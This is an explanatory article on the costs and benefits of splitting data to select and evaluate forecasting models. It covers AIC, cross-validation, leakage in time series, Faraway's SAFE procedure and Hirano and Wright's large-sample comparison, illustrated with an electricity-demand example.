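# The costs of splitting data to select a forecasting model: accuracy, stability and statistical inference

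## Why forecasters divide their data, and the ways of doing it

Data splitting means dividing a set of observations into parts and using each part for a different step in building a statistical model. In forecasting, the steps are usually to estimate several candidate models, choose one, and measure how well it predicts. Splitting guards against the common mistake of judging a model on the same observations that produced it, but it leaves fewer observations for each step. Economists, meteorologists and machine-learning researchers all split data, though in different places, and some statisticians argue that for many purposes it is better not to split it at all.

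### Good fit and good forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has ten years of monthly electricity demand for one region, 120 observations in all, and needs a forecast for month 121. Each of eleven candidate predictors, such as last month's demand, industrial output and the price of gas, can go into a linear regression or stay out, which makes 2<sup>11</sup> = 2,048 possible models. The forecaster estimates each model by least squares, which finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between the model's values and the data.

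Choosing the model with the smallest gaps would mean choosing the largest model. An extra predictor can never worsen a least-squares fit, since its coefficient could always be zero, and even an irrelevant predictor will match some chance variation in those 120 months that will not recur in month 121. Suppose that only one of the eleven predictors matters and that the unpredictable part of demand has variance 1. A regression that includes this predictor and has *k* coefficients, estimated from *n* observations, has an expected average squared error of 1 − *k*/*n* on those observations and about 1 + *k*/*n* on new ones of the same kind. For the correct model, with a constant and one slope, these errors are 0.983 and 1.017. For the model with all eleven predictors, they are 0.900 and 1.100. Statisticians use the term overfitting when a larger model fits the existing data more closely but forecasts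 less accurately, as it does here.

Forecasters care about a model's error on new observations, usually measured by the mean squared prediction error, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Part of this error is noise that no model could predict. The rest comes from wrong or imprecise coefficients, and only this part depends on how the forecaster selects and estimates the model.

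### Training, validation and test subsamples

The common remedy is to hold some observations out of estimation. Forecasters fit the candidate models on a training subsample, choose among them on a validation subsample, and measure the chosen model's error on a test subsample. A 60/20/20 split of the 120 months gives 72 months for training, 24 for validation and 24 for testing.

A reliable estimate of the chosen model's error needs test months that were not used to choose it. The model was chosen because its validation error was the lowest of 2,048, and the lowest of many noisy numbers is partly low by luck.

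The proportions vary between studies. *DPAL* (2026), a paper on forecasting financial series, uses roughly 70% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. It splits one dataset, in date order, into 2,399 training, 344 validation and 685 test observations. Some writers swap the meanings of "validation" and "test", and econometricians often distinguish only between an in-sample period, used for both estimation and selection, and an out-of-sample period, used for evaluation.

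### The procedures, step by step

**In-sample selection** involves no division. The forecaster fits every candidate to all 120 months and then corrects each fit for the number of coefficients. The best-known correction is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) describe as the first selection criterion to gain widespread attention. Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, compare several of the procedures set out here, and they write the AIC of a model *m* as

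$$\text{AIC}(m) = 2\,\ell(\hat\beta(m)) - 2\,n(m).$$

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the fitted model, and *n*(*m*) is the number of estimated coefficients. The highest score wins. Most software reverses the sign, so that the lowest score wins. For a regression with normally distributed errors, Rob Hyndman's note *AIC calculations* gives that version as

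$$\text{AIC} = 2k + n\log(\text{MSE}) + C,$$

where MSE is the average squared error of the fit and *C* depends only on the sample size. Some programs omit *C*, so two of them can print different values for the same model without changing the ranking.

With *n* = 120, an extra coefficient improves the AIC score only if it cuts the average squared error by more than about 1.7 percent. An irrelevant predictor does this roughly 16 percent of the time. If the ten irrelevant predictors in the example are unrelated to one another, selecting by AIC will include between one and two of them on average, so it limits overfitting but does not prevent it.

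**Validation selection with refitting** compares the candidates by their forecast errors instead of by a formula. The forecaster fits each candidate to months 1–72 and forecasts month 73, then fits it to months 1–73 and forecasts month 74, and so on up to month 120, which gives 48 forecast errors per candidate. The forecaster picks the candidate with the smallest average squared error and estimates it again on all 120 months, including the 48 used to choose it, before forecasting month 121. Hirano and Wright call this the out-of-sample method and describe it as common practice, though their version scores each forecast by its likelihood rather than the more familiar squared error.

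**A strict split** rules out that double use. The forecaster might use AIC to select predictors from months 1–60, then discard the coefficients and estimate new ones from months 61–120 alone. If the two halves are independent, chance patterns that led to a predictor's selection cannot also inflate its coefficient. Hirano and Wright note that forecasters seldom use this method. Faraway (2018), in *Does Data Splitting Improve Prediction?*, points out that a strict split lets the analyst choose the model by any means, including graphs and personal judgement, because the observations used to estimate it played no part in the choice. Faraway also proposes a compromise called SAFE ("split analysis, full estimate"), which uses one part of the data to select the model and all of the data to estimate it. SAFE gives up the strict separation in return for more precise coefficients.

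**A three-way split** adds a test. In its usual form, the forecaster fits the candidates to months 1–72, compares their errors on months 73–96, and measures the winner's error on months 97–120. The forecaster may re-estimate the winner on months 1–96 before testing it. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a neural network for forecasting, instead kept the parameters from the training period throughout the test. If the forecaster re-estimates on all 120 months after the test, the forecast will come from coefficients that should be better but have not themselves been tested. A stricter form, which Faraway traces to several textbooks, uses one part for selection, another for estimation and the last for validation.

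The table shows how each procedure would use the 120 months.

| Procedure | Months that choose the model | Months that estimate it | Months that judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample selection by AIC | 1–120 | 1–120 | none |
| Validation selection with refitting | 73–120, by errors of models fitted to earlier months | 1–120 | none |
| Strict split | 1–60 | 61–120 | none |
| SAFE | 1–60 | 1–120 | none |
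| Three-way split | 73–96, by errors of models fitted to months 1–72 | 1–72, or 1–96 after refitting | 97–120 |

The "none" in the last column is optional. A forecaster can set aside the last 24 months to test the result of any of these procedures, but the procedure then has only the first 96 months to work with instead of all 120.

### Why the order of dates matters

When observations have no natural order, as with patients in a survey, forecasters normally divide them at random. Random division also allows cross-validation, which repeats the division so that every observation is used for validation. Five-fold cross-validation of 120 observations fits each model five times, each time to 96 observations, and averages its errors over the five groups of 24 left out.

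Randomly splitting a time series puts some training months after the months they help to predict, so the model learns from data no forecaster could have had at the time. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, so a model trained on March and May can predict April more easily than it could in a real forecast. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured the effect on pure noise, where there is nothing to predict. Five-fold cross-validation gave an information coefficient (the correlation between forecasts and outcomes) of +0.32 with shuffled observations, but +0.004 with five unbroken blocks of time. The training sets contained the same amount of future data in both cases, so the inflated score came from how close the future observations were to the ones being predicted.

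Li proves that in any design where training data always precede test data, the smallest training set and the total period tested cannot add up to more than the whole sample. If the first model in the example needs 72 months, at most 48 of the 120 are left for checking forecasts. Five-fold cross-validation can use 96 months in every fit and check all 120 because it allows training data to come after test data.

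Future information can also leak in before any model is fitted. In *Forecast evaluation for data scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) simulated a random walk, a series in which each value is the last one plus noise, so the best possible forecast is the last value. That forecast had a root mean squared error of 3.46. They then tested a more elaborate method that first separates the series into slow and fast components. Its error was 5.65 when they repeated the separation within each training set. When they separated the whole series once, including the test period, the error fell to 3.12, so the method appeared to beat the best possible forecast. To avoid this kind of leak, *DPAL* computes its standardization statistics from the training data alone.

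Splitting by date has exceptions. Hewamalage and colleagues accept random cross-validation for models that predict a series purely from its own recent values, provided that the remaining errors are uncorrelated over time, and they recommend it when a series is too short for anything else. Seasonality can be another reason to split at random. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) used a weather record of only three years and assigned whole calendar dates at random, 85 percent to training, 10 percent to validation and 5 percent to testing. A test period of that size at the end of the record would have covered about 55 days of a single season. Keeping each date whole removes the worst overlap between the sets, but weather persists from one day to the next, so the test errors may still be somewhat too low.

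### Fixed, expanding and rolling windows

A forecaster who keeps the data in date order must still decide which past months to use for each new forecast. With a fixed window, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, from months 1–72, and uses them for every forecast from month 73 on. With an expanding window, also called recursive estimation, the forecaster re-estimates the coefficients for each forecast, using months 1–72, then 1–73, then 1–74. With a rolling window, the forecaster also re-estimates them each time but drops the oldest month to keep the length at 72, using months 1–72, then 2–73, then 3–74.

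Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, point out that an expanding window uses the data most efficiently if the relationships in the series are stable. If those relationships drift, data from old months can distort the estimates, and a rolling window may do better despite its smaller sample. A fixed window takes little computation, which matters for models that take days to fit.

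The window is separate from the forecast origin, the date at which a forecast is made. A forecaster could predict the next 24 months at once from month 96, or could move the origin forward a month at a time and issue a new forecast at each step. Svetunkov (2025) warns in *Rolling Origin* that, with a single origin, one outlier or sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one.

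### Intervals and tests

A model's average error over a 24-month test period would have been different over another 24 months. One of the two main ways statisticians express this kind of uncertainty is with a confidence interval, a range computed from the data by a rule meant to capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, commonly 95 percent. The interval's coverage is the share of samples in which it actually captures the true value. A nominal 95 percent interval with 80 percent coverage misses the true value in 20 percent of samples, four times as often as it should.

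A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that the chosen model forecasts no better than using last month's demand as the forecast. The test's size is the probability of rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. Power tends to be low when the test period is short. The standard formulas for intervals and tests assume that the analyst fixed the model before looking at the data, and they can fail badly when the analyst used the data to choose it.

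### Where the methods came from

*Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) made cross-validation a general method, but it describes the simple division of data into two parts as already "an old one". It traces the practice to a 1931 study by Larson, who divided educational data at random to see how far a regression's correlation shrank on new cases. In 1941 Horst, studying the prediction of success in marriage, found that performance dropped between the original sample and a check sample by an amount that depended strongly on how the predictor had been built. By 1968 Mosteller and Tukey had described leaving out one case at a time, which they said "squeezes the data almost dry".

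Stone's contribution was to use the left-out cases to choose the predictor as well as to assess it. Assessing that choice fairly requires leaving out a second case within each round, an early form of the separation between validation and test data. Three years later, *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion* (Stone, 1977) showed that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC lead to the same choice in large samples, even though AIC holds no data back.

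Data splitting for significance tests developed separately. In 1975 David Cox analysed a procedure that uses one part of the data to choose a hypothesis and the other part to test it. In forecasting, Armstrong and Grohman gave an early description of the moving origin in 1972, and Hirano and Wright credit Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) with advocating selection by out-of-sample errors. The appeal of out-of-sample evaluation was that it reproduces what a forecaster could have done at the time. Inoue and Kilian later argued for in-sample methods instead, essentially because holding observations back wastes them.

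## How smaller subsamples raise forecast error

Splitting the data leaves fewer months for estimating the coefficients and fewer for comparing the candidate models. Simple formulas can approximate both losses for the 120 months of electricity demand.

### Less precise coefficients

Suppose a regression contains the right predictors, with *k* coefficients in all, and the unpredictable part of demand has variance σ². The forecast error is then the new month's noise minus the error in the model's estimate of expected demand. The new noise played no part in the estimation, so the two are independent and their expected squares add up. The noise contributes σ². The estimation error comes from the noise that least squares absorbed from the *n* months it was fitted to. If *X* is the table of predictor values, with one row per month, the average variance of the fitted values over those months is

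$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\text{tr}\left[X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\right] = \frac{\sigma^2 k}{n},$$

because the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) always equals the number of coefficients. This gives the approximation already used for the electricity models, with a mean squared prediction error of about

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

In a model with only a constant, estimation error raises the expected squared forecast error above the noise variance σ² by σ²/*n*, the variance of a simple average of *n* observations. Each additional coefficient adds another σ²/*n*. With ten coefficients, cutting the sample from 120 months to 72 raises this excess from about 8 percent of the noise variance to 14 percent.

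This slightly understates the added error, because the predictors will take new values in the month to be forecast. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) prove in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* that least squares never does better on average at new predictor values than at those used to fit the model. When the linear model is correct, has no constant and has *k* normally distributed predictors, estimating its coefficients adds exactly σ²*k*/(*n* − *k* − 1) to the expected squared error. The table compares the two formulas for *k* = 10.

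| Months used for estimation | Excess by *k*/*n* | Excess by *k*/(*n* − *k* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 8% | 9% |
| 96 | 10% | 12% |
| 72 | 14% | 16% |
| 60 | 17% | 20% |
| 24 | 42% | 77% |

Because most of the forecast error is noise, cutting the estimation sample from 120 months to 72 raises the total mean squared prediction error by less than 7 percent under the exact formula. The increase becomes severe only when the number of coefficients approaches the number of observations. With 40 predictors, cutting the sample from 120 months to 60 would raise the excess error from 51 percent of the noise variance to 211 percent.

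These derivations assume independent observations. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, treat the case forecasters actually face, in which the model predicts the next value of the same series it was fitted to. For a stationary series predicted from its own last *k* values, they show that the excess error is close to

$$\frac{k}{N}\sigma^2 + \text{approximation error}(k),$$

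where *N* is the number of observations used in the fit. The approximation error is what the model loses by ignoring older values, and it falls as *k* grows. So the *k*/*n* rule survives in stationary series, but it can fail elsewhere. For a random walk, Ing and Wei cite an earlier result that the excess error in forecasting the same series is only about 15 percent of the excess in forecasting an independent copy of it.

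### Less reliable choices

Now suppose the forecaster compares two models on *m* validation months. In each month, the loss difference is the squared error of the worse model minus that of the better one. Call its average *d* and its standard deviation *s*. If the months are independent, the average difference over the validation period has mean *d* and standard deviation *s*/√*m*, and is roughly normal. The worse model wins when this average comes out negative, which has probability

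$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{m}}{s}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Arlot and Lerasle (2012), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, use the same ratio of mean to standard deviation to compare selection methods, and call it a heuristic.

If the noise variance is 1, *d* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, validation selects the worse model about 27 percent of the time with 24 validation months, 19 percent with 48 and 9 percent with 120. Reducing this risk to 5 percent would take 174 months, or 14.5 years.

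Choosing the wrong model raises expected error by only *d*, however. The expected regret, meaning the expected error of the selected model minus that of the best candidate, is 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.027 with 24 months and about 0.009 with 120. By the simple formula, estimating ten coefficients from 72 months instead of 120 adds 0.056 to expected error, so in this example imprecise coefficients add more error than unreliable selection does.

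The standard deviation of the loss difference also depends on the gap. If the better model has no error beyond the noise, and the worse one adds an error with mean square *d*, the standard deviation is about 2σ√*d*. Models with similar accuracy then make similar errors, so much of the noise cancels in the comparison. With 24 validation months, the expected regret peaks at roughly 0.03, for a gap of about 0.24. Smaller gaps cause more selection mistakes, but each one adds less error, and larger gaps are easy to detect. Arlot and Lerasle argue more generally that a selection method needs to rank models correctly mainly when their errors differ substantially.

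The electricity forecaster has 2,048 candidates, which gives luck many more chances. A result in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) limits the damage for *M* fixed candidates and *m* independent validation observations:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat h) \le 2\min_h \ell(h) + C\,\frac{(\sigma^2+1)\log(eM)}{m}.$$

Here ℓ is a candidate's mean squared prediction error above the noise, ĥ is the selected candidate, and *C* is a constant that the paper does not specify. The result assumes that the forecasts and the true expected values lie between 0 and 1. The last term grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and is about five times as large for 2,048 models as for two, so about five times as many validation months would offset the larger search. Because the result is an upper bound with an unknown constant, it shows how the added error grows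 but not how large it is.

The choice is less reliable than the normal formula implies, for two reasons. First, the training sample may happen to produce an unusually good or bad model. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, separate the variance of a validation score into noise from the validation observations, which shrinks as their number grows, and variation in the quality of the trained model, which extra validation data cannot reduce. Second, the months are not independent. If each month's loss difference has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, and the correlation halves with each further month, 24 months give only about as much information as 8 independent ones, and the chance of a wrong choice in the example rises from 27 to 36 percent.

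Splitting the data repeatedly helps where the data permit it. For estimating a variable's distribution from independent observations, Arlot and Lerasle calculate that the variance relevant to selection changes with the number of folds *V* roughly in proportion to 1 + 4/(*V* − 1), at least in some cases. This factor is 5 for two folds, 2 for five and 1.4 for ten, so using more than ten folds brings little further gain.

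### What refitting recovers

Re-estimating the chosen model on all 120 months removes the extra estimation error caused by the smaller subsample. With ten coefficients, the error added by estimation falls back from 14 percent of the noise variance to 8 percent. If the wrong model was chosen, refitting only estimates it more precisely.

Splitting the data also biases selection toward small models. Validation errors measure how well each candidate forecasts when fitted only to the training months, and a short training sample raises the error of large models most. Suppose an extra predictor would reduce the error by 0.011 if its coefficient were known exactly. Estimating that coefficient adds 1/72 ≈ 0.014 to the error in a 72-month sample and 1/120 ≈ 0.008 in the full record. The predictor would therefore improve the final model, which is fitted to the full record, but validation will tend to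 reject it because it makes a model fitted to 72 months less accurate.

Shao proved a large-sample version of this result for linear regression in 1997, as Arlot and Celisse report. Cross-validation that trains on a fraction λ of the data, averaged over all possible divisions, selects models as AIC would if its penalty were multiplied by (1 + λ)/(2λ). Training on 60 percent of the data makes the penalty a third larger, and training on 80 percent makes it an eighth larger. The expanding window in the electricity example is less affected than a single split at month 72, because its training sample grows from 72 months to 119.

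Arlot and Celisse note that a heavier penalty can help by compensating for noisy scores, especially when the predictable part of the series is weak. In the example above, rejecting the extra predictor raises the final model's forecast error by only 0.003.

### What a test score measures

The expected test score depends on the size of the training sample. A ten-coefficient model has an expected squared error of about 1.14 when trained on 72 months and about 1.08 when refitted to all 120. Reporting the test score for the refitted model would overstate its error by 5 percent. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the same warning in *Model validation in machine learning* about a 50/50 split, where the tested model is trained on only half the data available to the final one.

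*Bootstrap Bias Corrected Cross Validation applied to Super Learning* (2020) measured this effect on artificial data. Cross-validation gave noticeably lower accuracy scores than models trained on the whole sample achieved on unseen data. Training the models on 90 percent of the sample brought the scores much closer together, so most of the gap came from the smaller training sets. For models with a fixed number of coefficients, this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, describe it as negligible compared with the random variation in the score. It can matter more when the number of predictors grows with the sample.

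Their main result is a proof that, for least squares with normal noise of constant variance, a cross-validation score is independent of the true error of the model fitted to all the data, given the predictor values. The score depends only on the residuals, which in this setting contain no information about how far the estimated coefficients are from the true ones. The same holds for a single split followed by refitting. An unusually good score is therefore no reason to think that the final coefficients are unusually good. The score is better understood as an estimate of the average error of models that the same procedure would produce from other samples.

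Faraway doubts that holding back a test subsample is usually worthwhile, because doing so worsens the forecasts being tested. Faraway would reserve test data mainly when others cannot rely on the analyst's own estimate of forecast quality, as in a prediction competition or under a regulatory requirement, and would otherwise use something like ten-fold cross-validation.

### The cost of using the same data twice

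All the arguments so far are for using more data in each step. The argument for a strict split depends on the data reuse cost, which is the loss in predictive performance from selecting and estimating a model on the same observations. Faraway separates this cost from the others by comparing the procedure's performance with how it would perform given better data.

Let *g*(*Z*, *M*) be the expected score of model *M* when estimated from data *Z*, with high scores being bad. Let M̂ be the model that the procedure selects from the sample *Z<sub>n</sub>*, and *M*\* the one it would select from unlimited data *Z*<sub>∞</sub>. Finally, let *Z<sub>n</sub><sup>F</sup>* be a fresh sample of the same size that played no part in the selection. Then the expected score of the whole procedure is

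$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,g(Z_n,\hat M) ={}& g(Z_\infty,M^*) && \text{best possible}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}\left[g(Z_\infty,\hat M)-g(Z_\infty,M^*)\right] && \text{selection cost}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}\left[g(Z_n^F,\hat M)-g(Z_\infty,\hat M)\right] && \text{estimation cost}\\
&+ \mathbb{E}\left[g(Z_n,\hat M)-g(Z_n^F,\hat M)\right] && \text{data reuse cost.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The identity is exact because the intermediate terms cancel. An unnecessary predictor adds no selection error, since its coefficient would be zero with unlimited data. The harm it does comes from estimation error and reuse error. Under a strict split, the reuse error is zero on average because the half used for estimation was not used to select the model.

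The electricity example, with its ten irrelevant predictors, shows how much selecting and estimating on the same data can increase error. Of these predictors, AIC selects those whose estimated coefficients are more than about 1.41 standard errors from zero. If their coefficients were re-estimated on fresh data, the squared error of each would average one squared standard error. When the same months are used for both selection and estimation, the average is 3.6 squared standard errors, because an irrelevant predictor is selected only when chance has pushed its estimated coefficient far from zero.

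The next table gives the total expected excess error as a share of the noise variance, assuming that the predictors are unrelated to one another and the months are independent. AIC always selects a "strong" relevant predictor. A "weak" one has a true coefficient three standard errors from zero in the full 120-month record, so AIC omits it 6 percent of the time with all 120 months and 24 percent with 60.

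| Procedure | Strong relevant predictor | Weak relevant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AIC and estimation on all 120 months | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Strict split, 60 months for each step | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| SAFE: AIC on 60 months, estimation on all 120 | 0.047 | 0.062 |

With a strong predictor, using the same data to select and estimate the model accounts for 0.035 of the full-data procedure's 0.064 loss. The strict split avoids this reuse but loses nearly as much because its coefficients are less precise. SAFE, Faraway's hybrid, halves the loss from reuse, because half of the months it uses for estimation played no part in selection, and it keeps the precision of the full record. With a weak predictor, selecting from 60 months causes a large loss, so the strict split does worse than the full-data procedure and SAFE loses most of its advantage.

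### Faraway's four simulations

Faraway compared these procedures by simulation, using 4,000 replications for each combination of settings and giving one third, one half or two thirds of the data to selection. Faraway evaluated the whole predictive distribution by its log score, −log *f*(*y*), where *f*(*y*) is the forecast density at the observed value. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 10 percent in the probability given to the correct outcome. Unlike squared error, this score heavily penalizes overconfident forecasts, so Faraway included another procedure, called VALID, which selects and estimates on one part of the data and uses the rest only to correct the stated uncertainty.

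The simplest simulation involved the Box–Cox method, which chooses a transformation of the outcome, such as its logarithm or square root, before fitting a regression line. It used only five candidate transformations and samples of 18 or 48 observations. Using all the data both to choose the transformation and to fit the line beat the strict split in every setting, though by only 3 to 5 percent with 48 observations. SAFE always beat the strict split and often came close to the full-data result, with VALID in between. Reusing the data did little harm, as one would expect with so few transformations to choose from.

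In the variable selection simulation, stepwise AIC selected from 5 or 15 predictors using 60 observations. The full-data procedure again beat the strict split every time, mostly by a small margin. The strict split always did worst when two thirds of the data went to selection, because that left only 20 observations for estimation. SAFE always beat the strict split and often beat the full-data procedure, while VALID sometimes did badly. Faraway then added second-order terms, such as squares of the predictors, to the search, although the true model contained none. With this larger search, the strict split tended to beat the full-data procedure.

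The outlier simulation involved no choice of model. The procedure fitted a line to 18 or 48 observations, deleted any point whose standardized residual exceeded 3, and repeated this until no such points remained. With normal errors, the full-data procedure did better than the strict split. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are a real feature of the data, the strict split did better in the larger sample, because reusing the data did more harm than estimating from fewer observations. Deleting extreme points makes the remaining data look less noisy than the process that produced them, and the log score penalizes the resulting overconfidence when another extreme value occurs. SAFE did very well, but mainly because it restored the deleted points for the final fit. Faraway calls the deletion rule crude and does not recommend it, so this result is better evidence against careless data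 cleaning than for splitting in general.

The last simulation used logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no outcome, with 1, 3 or 5 possible predictors and 18 or 48 observations. The full-data procedure did better with one predictor. With three or five, the strict split did better when the predictors were related to the outcome, and the full-data procedure did better when none were. SAFE did better than the strict split in almost every case and sometimes better than the full-data procedure.

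### Are reuse costs unlimited?

Faraway concludes that splitting is the better strategy for prediction except in specific circumstances. The simulations alone hardly support this, since the full-data procedure did better than the strict split in every comparison in the Box–Cox and basic variable selection settings. The conclusion depends on Faraway's further argument that splitting is safer because halving the sample does limited and well-understood harm, whereas the harm from reusing data has no limit. Real analysts also search more widely than a simulated procedure does, because they look at graphs, try things out and change their minds.

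The argument holds when the search is open-ended and forecasts are judged by the log score. An analyst who keeps trying models until one fits almost perfectly will report almost no uncertainty, and the log score's penalty for a near-certain forecast that turns out wrong has no upper limit.

It is much weaker for a fixed list of candidates judged by squared error. In the electricity example, the ten irrelevant predictors can add at most 10/120 = 0.083 to the error through estimation and reuse combined, which is what including all of them would add. More generally, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds the bias in a selected estimate by the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much the choice depends on the noise in the data. When an analyst chooses one of 2,048 models, this information is at most 11 bits, however the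 choice is made. The bound applies to bias in the reported estimate rather than to forecast error, but it also supports the view that the harm from reusing data depends on the extent of the search.

In *Conditional predictive inference post model selection*, Leeb (2009) studied regressions in which the same sample both selects and estimates the model, including cases with more candidate models than observations. Under conditions on the number and complexity of the candidates, prediction intervals had close to their stated coverage and were nearly as short as if the analyst had known the best model in advance. This suggests that reusing data is not always dangerous, even in a large search, though the conditions exclude the informal search that worries Faraway most.

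The loss of accuracy from splitting is limited only when each part has many more observations than the model has coefficients. Faraway accepts this and recommends using the full data when the number of parameters approaches half the number of observations, or when the choice is a simple one among few options. For an open-ended search, Faraway recommends SAFE over the strict split, with an even division as the default. An analyst who splits the data and finds the parts too small can still return to the full data, but one who has already looked at all the data cannot switch to a split.

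All four simulations used independent observations divided at random, and Faraway limits the advice to such data. With a time series, the forecaster would normally select a model on the older months and estimate it on the newer ones. Months on either side of the split resemble each other, so the estimation sample is not completely independent of the data used for selection. A model chosen from old data may also no longer be the best one if the relationships between variables have changed.

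The best theoretical evidence for time series favours selecting and estimating a model on the same observations. Ing and Wei prove that this is asymptotically efficient when AIC chooses the number of lags and the stationary series depends on infinitely many of its own past values. In large samples, the excess error is no worse than the best candidate's, so the error added by reusing the data becomes negligible by comparison. Their candidates are models with one lag, two lags and so on, a far narrower search than one over every subset of eleven predictors. Hirano and Wright also find that conventional splitting often performs poorly in large samples for regressions with weak predictors.

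## Three ways of selecting a model compared in large samples

Hirano and Wright ask whether in-sample selection by AIC, validation selection with refitting, or a strict split gives the most accurate point forecasts when the candidate predictors are weak. Faraway used simulations to study a similar question, partly because the choice of procedure hardly matters in very large samples. Hirano and Wright avoid this problem by letting the predictors become weaker as the sample grows.

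### Predictors that stay hard to detect

When a candidate predictor and the noise both have variance 1, a regression on *n* observations estimates the predictor's coefficient β with a standard error of about 1/√*n*. If β is 0.2, it lies 2.2 standard errors from zero with 120 observations and 22 with 12,000. Any sensible procedure keeps the predictor in the larger sample, so a theory that holds β fixed while *n* grows describes a forecaster who already knows the right model.

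Hirano and Wright instead set

$$\beta = \frac{b}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and hold *b* fixed. They do not suppose that real coefficients shrink as data arrive. The device keeps the choice as uncertain in the theoretical large sample as it is in a real, limited one. The number *b* is the true coefficient measured in full-sample standard errors. When *b* is 2, AIC keeps the predictor about 72 percent of the time, however large the sample. No procedure can identify the best model with certainty, because the estimate of *b* always has a standard error of 1.

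The measure of performance is the normalised risk, *n*(MSPE − σ²), where MSPE is the mean squared prediction error and σ² the noise variance. Multiplying by *n* stops the excess error from vanishing as the sample grows. Leaving the predictor out gives a risk of *b*², and always including it gives a risk of 1, so it is worth including only if *b* is above 1 or below −1. Dividing the risk by *n* gives the excess error as a share of the noise variance, so with 120 months of data, a risk of 3 means an excess error of 2.5 percent.

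### The noise that comes from the order of the data

Let *Y* be the full-sample estimate of *b*, which is normal with mean *b* and variance 1. Let *Y*(*r*) be the sum of predictor times outcome over the first fraction *r* of the sample, divided by √*n*. Hirano and Wright prove that in large samples this running total behaves like

$$Y(r) = rY + U(r),$$

where *U* is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts at zero and returns to zero at the end of the sample. *U* is independent of *Y*, and its distribution does not depend on *b*.

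When the months are independent, their order carries no information about the true coefficient. Shuffling them leaves the full-sample estimate *Y* unchanged but changes *U*, which records whether the months that favoured the predictor came early or late. AIC depends only on *Y*, so it selects the same model before and after the shuffle. A strict split depends on *U* at the dividing date, and validation selection depends on the whole path of *U* from the first validation forecast onwards. Both procedures therefore add avoidable noise to the forecast.

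The result also holds for many models other than linear regression and allows some dependence over time. In 2018 Hirano and Wright corrected an assumption about an integral that was undefined at the start of the sample. Their results still hold because they need the integral only from a later point.

An analyst who divides data at random can see the same kind of noise by dividing the data again. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, re-examined data on 390 candidates for parliament in Sierra Leone. They used the lasso, a regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero, and chose the size of the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation. The two most common results, a model with 14 of the 48 candidate characteristics and a model with none, each came up in more than a fifth of the random divisions. A forecaster who splits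 by date never sees this variation, because the record has only one order.

### One candidate predictor

The procedures are easiest to compare with a single predictor and a strict split into equal halves. The estimates of *b* from the two halves are then

$$Z_{\text{first}} = Y + D, \qquad Z_{\text{second}} = Y - D,$$

where *D* is a standard normal variable that comes from the bridge. Each estimate has mean *b* and variance 2, and the two are independent. AIC keeps a predictor whose estimate is more than √2 standard errors from zero. On the full sample this means |*Y*| > √2. On the first half, where the standard error is √2, it means |*Z*<sub>first</sub>| > 2. The forecaster then uses the second half's estimate if the predictor passes, and zero otherwise.

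Write *p*(*b*) for the probability that the predictor passes in the first half. The two risks are

$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{AIC}}(b) &= \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-b)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{|Y|>\sqrt2\}\right] + b^2\,P(|Y|\le\sqrt2),\\
R_{\text{split}}(b) &= 2\,p(b) + b^2\,[1-p(b)].
\end{aligned}
$$

If the predictor is useless (*b* = 0), both procedures wrongly keep it 15.7 percent of the time. The strict split then estimates the coefficient from fresh data with variance 2, so its risk is 0.157 × 2 = 0.31. AIC estimates the coefficient from the same data it used for selection, so its squared error averages 3.6 when it keeps the predictor, as in the electricity example, and its risk is 0.57.

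With *b* = 2, the order reverses. AIC omits the predictor 28 percent of the time and has a risk of 1.64. The strict split omits it half the time and otherwise estimates its coefficient less precisely than AIC does, so its risk is 3.00. When *b* is very large, both methods always keep the predictor. AIC's risk is then 1, and the strict split's is 2 because it estimates the coefficient from half the data.

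The strict split has the lower risk only when *b* is below about 0.9, where the forecaster would do better to leave the predictor out. Its risk peaks at about 3.7 near *b* = 3, whereas AIC's never exceeds about 1.65. With 120 months, the gap at *b* = 2 is about 1.1 percent of the noise variance, which is small for one predictor but can add up over many.

The risk of validation selection has no comparably simple formula. Because validation selection refits on the full sample, its risk also falls to 1 when *b* is very large. For intermediate values, noisy selection raises its risk. Hirano and Wright find that it does worse than AIC and better than the strict split for most values of *b*.

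### Several predictors and samples of 100

With more predictors, the ranking depends on how many of them matter. In a 2017 supplement to *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, Hirano and Wright average the risk over coefficients spread evenly from −6 to 6 standard errors.

| Procedure | One predictor | Three predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Include every predictor | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| AIC | 1.16 | 3.29 |
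| Validation selection with refitting | 1.75 | 4.54 |
| Strict split | 2.43 | 7.05 |

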